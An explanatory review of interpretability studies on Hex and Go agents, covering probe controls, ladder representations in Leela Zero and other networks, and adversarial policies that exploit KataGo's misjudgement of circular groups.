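Lovering and colleagues trained each probe on roughly 2,000 boards and tested it on about 500. With so few boards, high accuracy could easily come from something other than the concept. For example, if the boards with a bridge happened to contain more black stones than the boards without one, a probe could do quite well by counting stones, and its accuracy would not show whether the network represents bridges.

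The control works as follows. The researcher picks one fixed rearrangement of the 81 cells, in which the contents of A1 always move to F7, say, and those of B1 to C2. The same rearrangement applies to every board, and each board keeps its original label. The shuffled boards go through the same trained network, and a new probe learns to predict the labels from the resulting activations. No information has gone missing, since the four cells of any particular bridge always land in the same four places. But those places no longer touch each other, so whatever the network has learned about connections is of no help. The score is

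selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on shuffled boards

As a hypothetical example, a bridge probe might get 94% on real boards and 70% on shuffled ones, a selectivity of 24 points. A probe for another concept might get 92% and 90%, a selectivity of 2 points. The probes are almost equally accurate on real boards, but the second probe's accuracy depends very little on the network's knowledge of Hex. A probe for the number of stones would show a similarly small gap, because shuffling a board doesn't change the count.

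The idea comes from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe can only memorise. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points, and the probe that had it could have learned the task almost regardless of what the language model's activations encoded.

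Other researchers have criticised this kind of control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels can create a rather trivial task, which is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives an example of a probe that selectivity would rank as the worst of several, but that a different comparison ranked as the best.

The Hex control avoids the first objection because it keeps the real labels. However, a shuffled board is unlike any position the network was trained on, so the activations may be poor in many ways. That would lower the control score and make the concept look better encoded than it is.

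### Building a test that the agent has to pass

The behavioural tests start from the same patterns. To test the bridge, the researcher

1. places a bridge somewhere on the 9×9 board;
2. joins each of its two stones to one of Black's edges with more black stones, so that the bridge is the only gap in Black's chain;
3. runs white stones up to the gap, so that White wins by breaking through it;
4. plays a white stone into one of the two shared cells and gives Black the move.

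The 3×3 position above is a small example of such a test. The agent passes if it fills the other shared cell. Lovering and colleagues generated 100 boards per concept, repeated this with three random seeds, and tested every checkpoint on the boards. They recorded both the move the search selected and the move the policy network rated highest without search.

Steps 2 and 3 are included because the agent has no incentive to win quickly. Its training rewards a win in thirty moves as much as a win in three. In one position from self-play, Black had three bridges that together guaranteed the win, and six moves that would help to finish the game. Most of the moves on the board had an estimated value above 0.98, including moves that did nothing. Lovering and colleagues had the agent play on from this position 100 times, and in 49 of the games it took more moves than it needed. MoHex wouldn't do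 this, because its programmers hard-coded it to finish quickly.

The agent would fail a test based on such a position about half the time just for delaying, so a test is fair only if the wrong reply loses. The researchers also varied the colour of the pattern's owner, whose turn it was, and whether the opponent had already intruded. The agent passed significantly less often when the pattern wasn't connected to the edges, but no other variation made a significant difference.

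### Does the search learn first?

By the end of training, the agent used all seven helpful concepts. More surprisingly, its moves began to pass the behavioural tests before the probes became accurate. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept before the network learns to encode it.

This order is plausible because the network learns to predict the search's choices, and representing the pattern helps it do so. Jones's measurements on 9×9 Hex are consistent with this. Each tenfold increase in training computation let an agent reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, until it was searching only a single node. The network had apparently learned some of what agents with less training had to find by searching during play.

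But the search may find winning moves without "discovering a concept". In the 3×3 test, one of the five empty cells wins immediately, so a 64-node search can try all five and find the win, even with an untrained network and no representation of a bridge. The same could happen to some degree on a 9×9 board, although it has more empty cells and the larger patterns take longer to play out. A general concept may form only later, when the network has to compress the right moves from many positions into its weights. The comparison also sets a pass rate against a probe's accuracy. These are different scales, so the length of the delay depends on the threshold chosen for counting each as "improved".

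There is also evidence that the network doesn't learn everything. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero agents on noughts and crosses, where they could check every legal position. The agents soon played optimally, yet the value head was wrong about many positions and sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a won game. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. In some cases the policy head chose the winning move while the value head predicted a loss. This can happen because the loss function has no term that makes the two heads agree. An agent's moves with search are therefore a poor guide to what its network has learned, which is why the separate record of the policy network's choices in Hex is valuable.

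Lovering and colleagues also found that probes for concepts that matter in short-term planning, near the end of the game, did best in the final layers, while probes for long-term concepts did best in the middle layers. The chess results fit this fairly well. Probes for many of Stockfish's general concepts stopped improving halfway through AlphaZero's network, whereas probes for the threat of mate on the next move kept improving up to the last layer. The last layers may hold whatever bears on the next few moves because they are used to choose a move, but neither study tested this.

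### Why the agent fills useless cells

Dead and captured cells needed a different test, since the right behaviour is to leave them alone. The agent plays the game out against itself from the test position and passes if neither side moves into the marked cells. At the end of training, it still made these pointless moves in about a quarter of the tests.

This test alone does not show that the agent never properly learned these two concepts. A move into a dead cell amounts to passing, and the effect of passing depends on the position. In a close fight, passing can lose the game, so training will discourage it. Once one side has a safe connection, passing no longer affects who wins. A test that runs to the end of the game includes many such positions, and in them the agent may well play in a dead cell even if it encodes the fact that the cell is dead.

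People have seen similar behaviour in AlphaGo. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, commentators described its 167th move, out of 211, as slack. Lovering and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have evaluated the game as already won.

The agent may also fail to recognise dead cells even in a close fight, with little effect on its play because it usually has a better move anyway. Positions where a move into a dead cell throws away a win would separate the two explanations. The tests for helpful concepts put a win at stake in this way, but those for dead and captured cells do not.

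### Two measurements without a link between them

The probes show that the network encodes bridges, and the tests show that the agent answers an intrusion correctly, but the study doesn't show that the encoding causes the correct answer. Testing that would require changing the representation and seeing whether the move changes, which Lovering and colleagues did not do. The network could encode bridges in one set of activations and compute its reply from another.

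This does happen in other kinds of network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured the damage to its word predictions. The damage did not correlate with how well a probe could read the property. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in a language model that answers "True" or "False". They removed equally large sets of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1.0% for random features.

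A network can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects changed the network's count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. A low probe score in Hex therefore wouldn't prove that AlphaZero doesn't use a concept.

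A later Hex paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), trained a 19×19 agent with transformer layers and plotted which cells those layers attend to. The plots highlight winning chains and safe connections, but they don't show that the agent's move depends on these patterns either. Researchers have since used interventions to test for this kind of dependence in Leela Chess Zero and in an agent for the puzzle game Sokoban.

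Passing a behavioural test is necessary but not sufficient for having the concept. In the 3×3 position, a player who only knows to block a chain that is one stone short of completion would also choose A2.

One remedy is to test positions in pairs. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) built 1,000 pairs of Go positions that differ in the location of a single stone. A certain move puts an enemy group in atari in the first position but not in the second, where the group has an extra liberty. A language model trained on Go labeled the move "atari" in about 73% of the first positions. But it labeled both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, and in most pairs it labeled the move "atari" both times.

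Chen and colleagues also built 500 positions where the atari is real but the opponent does better to play elsewhere. These test whether a player can tell both that a concept applies and that it isn't worth acting on, a distinction the dead-cell tests in Hex could not measure.

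## Go networks and ladders

A ladder is a chase in which one player puts the same group in atari again and again. It is the best-known case where a single stone on the other side of the board can decide whether an atari is worth playing. Ladders are among the first tactics Go players learn, yet programs that beat professionals still misplay them. Researchers have looked for ladders inside Go networks with three different methods, so ladders are also useful for comparing those methods.

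### A ladder, move by move

In an example position on a 7×7 board with columns A to G, White has a stone on C3, and Black has stones on B3, C2 and D2. The white stone has two liberties, C4 and D3, and it is Black's turn.

1. Black plays C4. The white stone is in atari, with one liberty left at D3.
2. White extends to D3. The group now has two stones and two liberties, D4 and E3.
3. Black plays E3, which is atari again.
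4. White extends to D4 and is back to two liberties, D5 and E4.
5. The pattern repeats, one step further along the diagonal each time: Black D5, White E4, Black F4, White E5, Black E6, White F5, Black G5, White F6.
6. Black plays F7 and White runs to G6, but the edge of the board is in the way and the group has only one liberty, G7. Black plays there and captures eight stones.

If White also has a stone on F6 at the start, the first ten moves are the same, but White's move to F5 connects the group to that stone. The group then has three liberties, and Black can no longer put it in atari. Black's own stones are also open to double atari. For example, a white stone on C5 would put C4 and D5 in atari at the same time. Go players call the stone on F6 a ladder breaker. It isn't next to any other stone at the start, and on a full-sized board it could be a dozen lines away from the fight, but it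 turns Black's first move from a winning capture into a serious mistake.

Human beginners learn how ladders work after a few examples. Facebook AI (2019), in announcing research on its Go program ELF OpenGo, explains that people quickly see that a ladder leads to one specific sequence and can jump to its final result. Each step repeats the last, so a player can trace the diagonal by eye and check whether any stone is in the way.

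A convolutional network has no such shortcut built in. At two points per layer, information from a breaker twelve lines away needs six layers to reach the first move of the chase. A 20-layer network has enough layers for that, so distance is only part of the problem. The network also can't repeat one step in a loop, so it must spread the calculation over layers with different weights. It has to learn the four diagonal directions separately, because its design doesn't treat a rotated ladder as equivalent to the original. And it gets few long examples to learn from, because strong players can usually tell who will win a ladder and don't play it out.

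Search helps less than one might expect. Facebook AI notes that even if each correct move has a high probability, the probability of choosing all of them in a long sequence is low. With a probability of 0.9 per move, all 30 moves of a ladder are correct only about 4% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because MCTS keeps returning to lines that are going well. But partway through the ladder, MCTS has to use the value head to identify those lines, and the value head may also evaluate the ladder incorrectly.

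### What ELF OpenGo got wrong

ELF OpenGo is Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. A prototype won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) retrained the program from scratch and tested its ladder play throughout training. They collected 100 games with ladders that the prototype had played on a public server for Go programs. They took the decisive position from each game and added its rotations and reflections, giving eight versions of each position.

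The rate of mistakes went up and down throughout training. It generally fell while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) stayed constant, rose after the researchers reduced the learning rate, and then fell again. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally reduced mistakes. But the program still made them late in training, even with the larger search, and Tian and colleagues conclude that it never fully mastered ladders.

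Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and resort to memorising specific situations. Facebook AI adds that each extra length of ladder probably needs extra training. Both are guesses from behaviour, since neither source looked inside the network. The test positions also come from games where a ladder was decisive, so the mistake rate doesn't show how often the program loses an ordinary game because of a ladder. Given its record, that probably doesn't happen very often. In some games against professionals, the program's estimate of its chances dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues mention ladders as one of the weaknesses behind such drops, but the humans couldn't hold on to their advantage.

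KataGo avoids much of the problem by using ordinary code to work out ladders and giving the network the results. Wu lists four ladder channels among the network's inputs. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture, in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks the points where a move would catch the opponent in a ladder. In a shorter training run, these channels were removed along with the other hand-made Go features and two small endgame rules, and KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. Because they were all removed together, the experiment doesn't show how much the ladder channels contributed.

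KataGo is a bad place to look for learned ladder reading because it receives ladder features as input. A probe that found ladders in its activations might only be detecting those features.

### Probing with human commentary

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their concepts from people's written comments on Go games. They collected 10,000 annotated games from the Go Teaching Ladder (the name is unrelated to the ladder tactic), an archive where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards have 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

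Tomlin and colleagues used the probes to predict, from a network's activations for a position, whether the comment on that position contained a given word. They chose the 30 most common Go terms in the comments, plus 60 ordinary words as controls. They probed two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 human games and played at a decent amateur level, and the other was ELF OpenGo.

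They scored each probe by its ROC AUC. Pick one position whose comment contains "ko" and one whose comment doesn't. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives the first position the higher score, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. These are the scores at the best layer for six of the terms:

| Term | Meaning | Imitation | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
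| Ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Sente | the initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The two networks gave very similar results, with a correlation of 0.97 across words. Go terms were significantly easier to predict than control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. Differences between the two networks may not be due to their training methods, because their inputs also differed. For example, the imitation network received ko and liberty information, while ELF OpenGo received a history of recent positions.

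Comments are noisy labels because reviewers leave out obvious ataris and mention things that never happened in the game. A probe can also predict a word without detecting what the word refers to. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than ko. The three best Go terms, "pincer", "joseki" (a standard local sequence) and "fuseki" (the opening), apply mainly to the early game, so a probe might score well on them just by detecting that the board is nearly empty.

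Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules that label four patterns directly from the board: cuts, eyes, walls and ladders. Probes for these patterns did much better than probes for words from the comments, with an average AUC of 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo. The pattern probes worked best in early layers, while the words were easiest to predict from middle and late layers. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers hold abstractions closer to the ones people write about.

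Ladders were by far the hardest of the four patterns to predict, but since the average score in ELF OpenGo was 0.98, ladders must still have scored around 0.9 or more. They were easier to predict from ELF OpenGo than from the imitation network, which often misplayed them. "Ladder" was not one of the 30 words, so this result does not depend on the commentary.

The rule marks a point if it is a group's last liberty and extending there would give the group exactly two liberties. In the 7×7 example, it marks D3 after Black's first move whether or not White has a stone on F6. The probe therefore tests whether a network represents the local shape of a ladder, not who wins it.

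### One channel in Leela Zero

In 2023, Haoxing Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied how a Go network predicts who wins a ladder. Du chose Leela Zero because its input contains only the stones, the recent history and whose turn it is. The network has 40 layers of 256 channels.

Du began with a method like the logit lens. On two example boards, the points with the highest probabilities were already close to the network's final top moves by layer 10, but the full set of probabilities didn't look much like the final one until after layer 30. The method works because what the network computes about a point tends to stay at that point, and many channels keep the same meaning over many layers. Some hold the positions of one player's stones from the first layer to the last. Channel 166 resembles the final move probabilities, and even after the first layer it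 is active only on empty points.

Reading the weights this way gave Du a prediction to check. Passing has no point on the board, so the policy head computes its score mostly from the top row of a grid of activations, with a little from the third row from the bottom. A position with attractive moves on the third row from the bottom should therefore make the network more likely to pass. Du built such a position and tested it in all four rotations. These are equivalent in Go, but the network gave passing two to three times the probability in the predicted orientation.

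For ladders, Du generated 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a breaker, with Black attacking and to move. Leela Zero's network gave the move that continues the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The network can therefore tell these simple ladders apart in a single pass, without search.

Du then patched activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one, and measured

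effect = (L_patched − L_without) / (L_with − L_without)

where each L is the logarithm of the ladder move's probability. L_without is −0.925 and L_with is −3.375. If a patch lowers the value to −2.15, its effect is 50%, because it moves the network halfway to the answer it would give with a breaker on the board.

When Du patched each of the 256 channels separately through all the layers, 152 had an effect of at least 1%. Patching connections between layers showed that the first five or so had an unusually large influence on the rest. Overwriting only channel 118 in those five layers had an effect of 79.9%, which takes the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%. This changes 1,805 of the 3.7 million numbers in the 40 layers. The next largest effect was 15.7%, from channel 244.

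In one of Du's examples, the network distinguishes the two boards almost as soon as its design allows. Information from the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the point where Black continues the ladder, and channel 118 clearly differs between the boards by layer 4.

Du tested whether channel 118 detects ladders by moving one black stone so that no ladder remained. The policy changed completely but channel 118 hardly changed, so the channel does not detect the ladder itself. It seems to respond to a stone in a certain direction, and later layers must combine this with the local shape. If so, the network does something like what human players do when they look along the diagonal instead of playing out the moves. The channel covers only ladders that run from upper right to lower left. Du's collaborators found similar early channels for the other three directions, as one would expect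 if the network had to learn each direction separately.

How the channel gets its values is less clear. Du traced the channel back to 154 layer-channel combinations, which together reproduced only about 40% of its effect. The boards were also quite easy. The breaker was always a single stone, and Du used only two starting lengths of ladder because the network judged shorter and longer ones much worse. That weakness fits the suspicion that Go networks learn the common ladders without learning a rule that covers all of them.

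### Adding transformer layers

If convolution's limited reach is the obstacle, layers without that limit should help. Ju and colleagues tested this with ResTNet, which mixes residual and transformer layers. To pass data from residual to transformer layers, the network turns each point of the board into a separate item with its own list of channel values.

The order of the layers strongly affects how well a network plays. Ju and colleagues trained several six-layer networks by self-play in 9×9 Go and matched them against four versions of KataGo. The network with six residual layers won 54.6% of its games, while the one with six transformer layers won 39.9%. A network with two residual layers followed by a transformer layer, repeated once, won 60.8%. Putting a transformer layer first resulted in a win rate of only 43.9%, apparently because the network needs to detect local patterns before it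 can relate them to each other.

The ladder experiment compared two ten-layer networks for the full-sized board, one with only residual layers and one that included three transformer layers. To save computation, both were trained on a million games by strong human amateurs, so neither is a self-play agent. Each network was then frozen, and a new output, a "ladder head", was trained to predict whether the defender would escape. The data were 1,655,000 ladders from human games, half of them successful escapes, and the test used 166,500 ladders.

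The ladder head was right 59.15% of the time on the convolutional network and 80.01% on the mixed one. It outputs a number between −1 (captured) and 1 (escaped). The first figure is better than it looks, because any output between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as "unknown" and is scored as wrong, even if its sign is correct.

With this many examples, the head may have learned part of the ladder calculation itself, so Ju and colleagues go a bit too far in arguing that it can only succeed if the frozen network already contains ladder information. Transformer layers might make that learning easier simply by gathering information from the whole board. An untrained network of each design would be the obvious control, but the paper compares only the two trained ones. The 21-point gap is still hard to dismiss, particularly since mixed networks also play better and are better at handling the circular groups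 that KataGo misjudges. KataGo's developers have since added support for transformers and describe them as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation.

### Three answers about one skill

| | Tomlin and colleagues | Du | Ju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ELF OpenGo and an imitation network | Leela Zero | two networks trained on human games |
| What they looked for | a move that starts or continues a ladder | a stone that breaks the ladder | whether the defender escapes |
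| Method | linear probes | activation patching | a trained ladder head |
| Result | readable, but the hardest of four patterns | one early channel has 79.9% of the effect | 59% (convolution only), 80% (mixed) |

Differences in the networks, ladders and measurements could explain why Du found a convolutional network that tells ladders apart by its fifth layer and Ju and colleagues found one that barely represents the outcome at all. Du's network has 40 layers and was trained by self-play. The network Ju and colleagues studied has ten layers, trained on human games, and ten are just enough for information to cross the board, which leaves few layers to process it. Du's ladders were also artificial and simple, while ladders in real games run into many different arrangements of stones. And Du measured an average shift in probability, which can be large even if the network gets many individual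 ladders wrong.

Convolutional Go networks most likely learn the local shape of a ladder well and learn to check for an obvious breaker in each direction, but can't reliably combine the two when the ladder is long or the board is crowded. This would also explain ELF OpenGo's mistakes. It is still a guess, because nobody has applied the three methods to the same network and the same positions. ELF OpenGo's ladder positions would be a good place to start. If a channel like 118 failed to respond in exactly the positions that the program misplays, that would connect the mechanism to the mistakes.

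The probes and the ladder head cover many more positions, but only Du's experiment shows that the network uses what the researcher found.

### Go research since 2025

Much recent work tries to explain Go in words or uses KataGo as a measuring instrument, and does not examine the networks' activations. Chen and colleagues ran their atari tests on a version of the language model LoGos. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes LoGos's training data, which include 10 million positions annotated by KataGo and 100,000 pieces of commentary. Chen and colleagues trained the model further on commentary that Tomlin and colleagues had collected, but it still recognised only 58.0% of ataris against groups of five or more stones, compared with 69.8% against groups of two. Following a ladder requires recognising atari against larger and larger groups, because the group being chased grows with every step.

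The model's labels for moves also correlated with its choice of move, even when the labels were wrong. Some positions offered a move that looked like an atari but wasn't, along with a much better move. When the model clearly preferred one of the two, it preferred the false atari in 90.8% of cases if it had called that move an atari, and in 50.0% if it hadn't. At most about a tenth of the positions gave a clear preference, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the label causes the choice.

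*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) draws on the same archive of reviews. It pairs about 69,000 reviewed positions with KataGo's numerical evaluations, so that a program can check explanations against them. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) have language models write each explanation as a small program that is true or false of a position. A good explanation should be true after the engine's move and false after a weaker alternative, including in new positions. In chess, the best model averaged 3.1% on this test when asked directly and 29.6% when it first built up a stock of general motifs. The method also finds useful concepts in Go. Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning.

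Two other projects describe Go positions using engine output or exact solutions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position with a network that links its groups of stones, built partly from KataGo's prediction of who will own each point. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) computes proven answers to problems about whether a group can survive, and recommends such answers as a basis for interpreting AlphaZero-style programs. Proven answers would let researchers repeat Du's kind of experiment on harder tactics, where even strong players may not know the right move.

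## KataGo and the circular groups it misjudges

Go programs were well known to struggle with ladders before anyone looked inside the networks. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a different weakness by training an opponent to look for one. Their opponent, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, learned to beat KataGo by exploiting its poor judgement of large groups that form a ring. Apparently nobody had learned to do this before, although KataGo has been public since 2019 and many amateurs and professionals study with it.

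David Wu, KataGo's developer, writes in a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go* that Go programs were already known to misjudge one kind of ring, the "two-headed dragon". An opponent that steered games towards such positions was new.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their program, the adversary, in games against a fixed KataGo network rather than by self-play. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Unlike the usual tree search, the adversary's search took a move from KataGo's policy head wherever it was KataGo's turn. This required running KataGo's network on chosen positions, but not seeing its weights.

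The adversary first trained against early KataGo checkpoints because it would have learned little from losing every game to a much stronger opponent. Each time it was winning often enough, it advanced, first through later checkpoints and then to KataGo with more and more search.

The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass and end the game when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and trained another adversary, which won by capturing large rings of stones. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

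The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games using 600 visits (simulations) per move against KataGo's 4,096. Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits already make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary is nevertheless a weak Go player. One of Wang's co-authors, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On the public Go server KGS, the adversary played more than 2,300 games and was ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. A program stronger than KataGo would beat amateurs easily, so the adversary's wins must come from an error specific to KataGo. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't help and may have made it worse.

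This comparison may be unfair because the adversary's search assumes that its opponent moves like KataGo, which puts it at a disadvantage against humans. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage but doubt that modeling humans better would change much, because the adversary also does badly against some other KataGo checkpoints.

Humans can also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. But Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand at 100,000 visits per move, so KataGo isn't the only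 program with this weakness.

### A capture that KataGo does not foresee

Wang and colleagues include an expert's analysis of a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%, which a strong human would have agreed with. From move 20, the adversary built a small group of stones in one quadrant, and the group looked dead by ordinary standards. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

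KataGo's stones surrounded the small group and joined on the far side to form a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly enclosed this ring from the outside. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, but not afterward. If it had, it would have won by a huge margin. The expert thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves.

KataGo's evaluations show that it wasn't taking a calculated risk. In typical losses, its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the ring is captured, often just one move earlier.

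As with ladders, search corrects the error only partly, because it relies on the same value head. The evaluation changes only when the search goes deep enough to reach the capture. The team tested this on ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary, each being KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight.

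The fully trained adversary set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 in the lower-search games. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Positions that differ by one stone

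To look for the error inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, taken from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The change affects the score by at most one point and doesn't alter any group's survival or liberties, or which moves are best. A human would judge the two boards alike, but many KataGo checkpoints evaluate them very differently.

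The team ran the network on both boards without search and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board, especially two labelled M4 and K15.

They then kept the ring on the board and compared the checkpoint that the adversary had beaten with a later one whose training included ring positions. The same channels stood out, so training on rings had changed the network in much the same place as breaking the ring did. These channels also differed in a pair the team had built by hand and, more faintly, in a pair where the ring was safe anyway. As a control, they moved a stone on a board where the ring was already broken, and M4 and K15 showed nothing unusual.

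Wang and colleagues warn that the layer-26 channels may not be the source of the error, which may start earlier in the network. When whole layers are compared, the two checkpoints begin to differ noticeably at about layer 16, and especially at layers 21 and 22.

It's also possible that these channels don't represent rings specifically. Breaking the ring changes the network's evaluation of who is winning, so a channel that only tracked this evaluation would show the same pattern. It would also differ less when the ring is safe anyway. A useful control would be a pair of ordinary positions whose evaluations differ just as much.

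Activation patching, which Du used on ladders, would be a stronger test. A researcher could copy the activations of channels M4 and K15 from the run with the broken ring into the run with the intact ring and see whether the evaluation improves. Wang and colleagues suggested intervening on these channels but did not do so.

### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu has proposed an explanation for why rings in particular cause trouble. Because convolutions work locally, the network has to add up a large group's liberties step by step. Wu suggests that some channels learn to pass a running count from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties to the number arriving from one side and sending the sum on to the other.

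Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of 3 from the stones to its east and 1 from the stones to its west. It passes 4 to the west and 2 to the east, and the whole group has 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 liberties. This works for a line of stones or a group with branches because every path ends, so the count eventually stops rising.

Suppose 16 stones form a closed ring around a 3×3 area and have three liberties in total, each next to only one stone. The following table gives the count at one stone that has no liberties of its own, assuming the stone opposite has none either. In the last column, an enemy stone replaces the opposite stone and breaks the ring.

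| Steps | Count in the ring | Count in the broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 32 | 12 | 3 |

After eight steps, the numbers arriving from the two sides have together covered the ring once, and the count is correct. After 16, the numbers from each side have gone all the way round, so every liberty has been counted twice. A 40-layer network with two steps per layer can take 80 steps, or five laps in each direction, which would bring the count to 30.

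Now suppose that the enemy stones enclosing the ring have five liberties. In a race to capture, the ring's three liberties are too few. If the network's count is 6 or 12, the ring looks safe, and there seems to be no reason to defend it. (These numbers are invented, and the real network needn't keep such an exact count.)

Wu compares this to a common programming mistake. Code that follows connections without recording where it has already been works on branching shapes but never stops on a loop. Keeping that record takes extra memory, and training does little to reward a network for learning to keep it. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't otherwise safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, but a few layers can recognise the whole shape.

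Experiments support some of this. Wu edited many problem positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, and the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. Wu also found that the AlphaZero-style programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo badly misjudge rings. KataGo's predictions changed a lot within two months once a few tenths of a percent of its training games began with rings on the board, which fits the idea that the network had trained on too few of them.

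The counting mechanism is still a conjecture. None of these experiments found a running count in the activations. Wu says the idea is "without explicit evidence or confirmation", but puts the chance that it is broadly right at more than 70%. Researchers could test it by training probes to predict the liberty count of ordinary groups, then applying them to circular groups to see whether the predicted count keeps growing from layer to layer.

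The adversary's training history also suggests that KataGo's network may miscount the liberties of large groups in general, and that rings may be the case that is hardest to correct with search. About 220 million steps into training, the adversary was beating a KataGo that played without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which weren't rings. Moderate search was enough to stop that attack.

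### Repairs and their limits

In the first repair, in December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from selected positions with circular groups. Some of these positions showed the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits per move.

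Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough fixes would work. They attacked two later KataGo networks, which had at least twice as much training on ring positions. Against the December 2023 network, a retrained adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another adversary beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring.

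Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and an adversary in alternation, each against the latest version of the other. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but lost many games to the last one. A separately trained adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo, used less than 5% as much training computation as the final version. It won 81% of its games against that version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

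For the third repair, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a kind of transformer first used on images. They trained it entirely on its own self-play games. By their estimate it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. These are the results of the best ring attacks on each repaired program at 65,536 visits per move:

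| Repair | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

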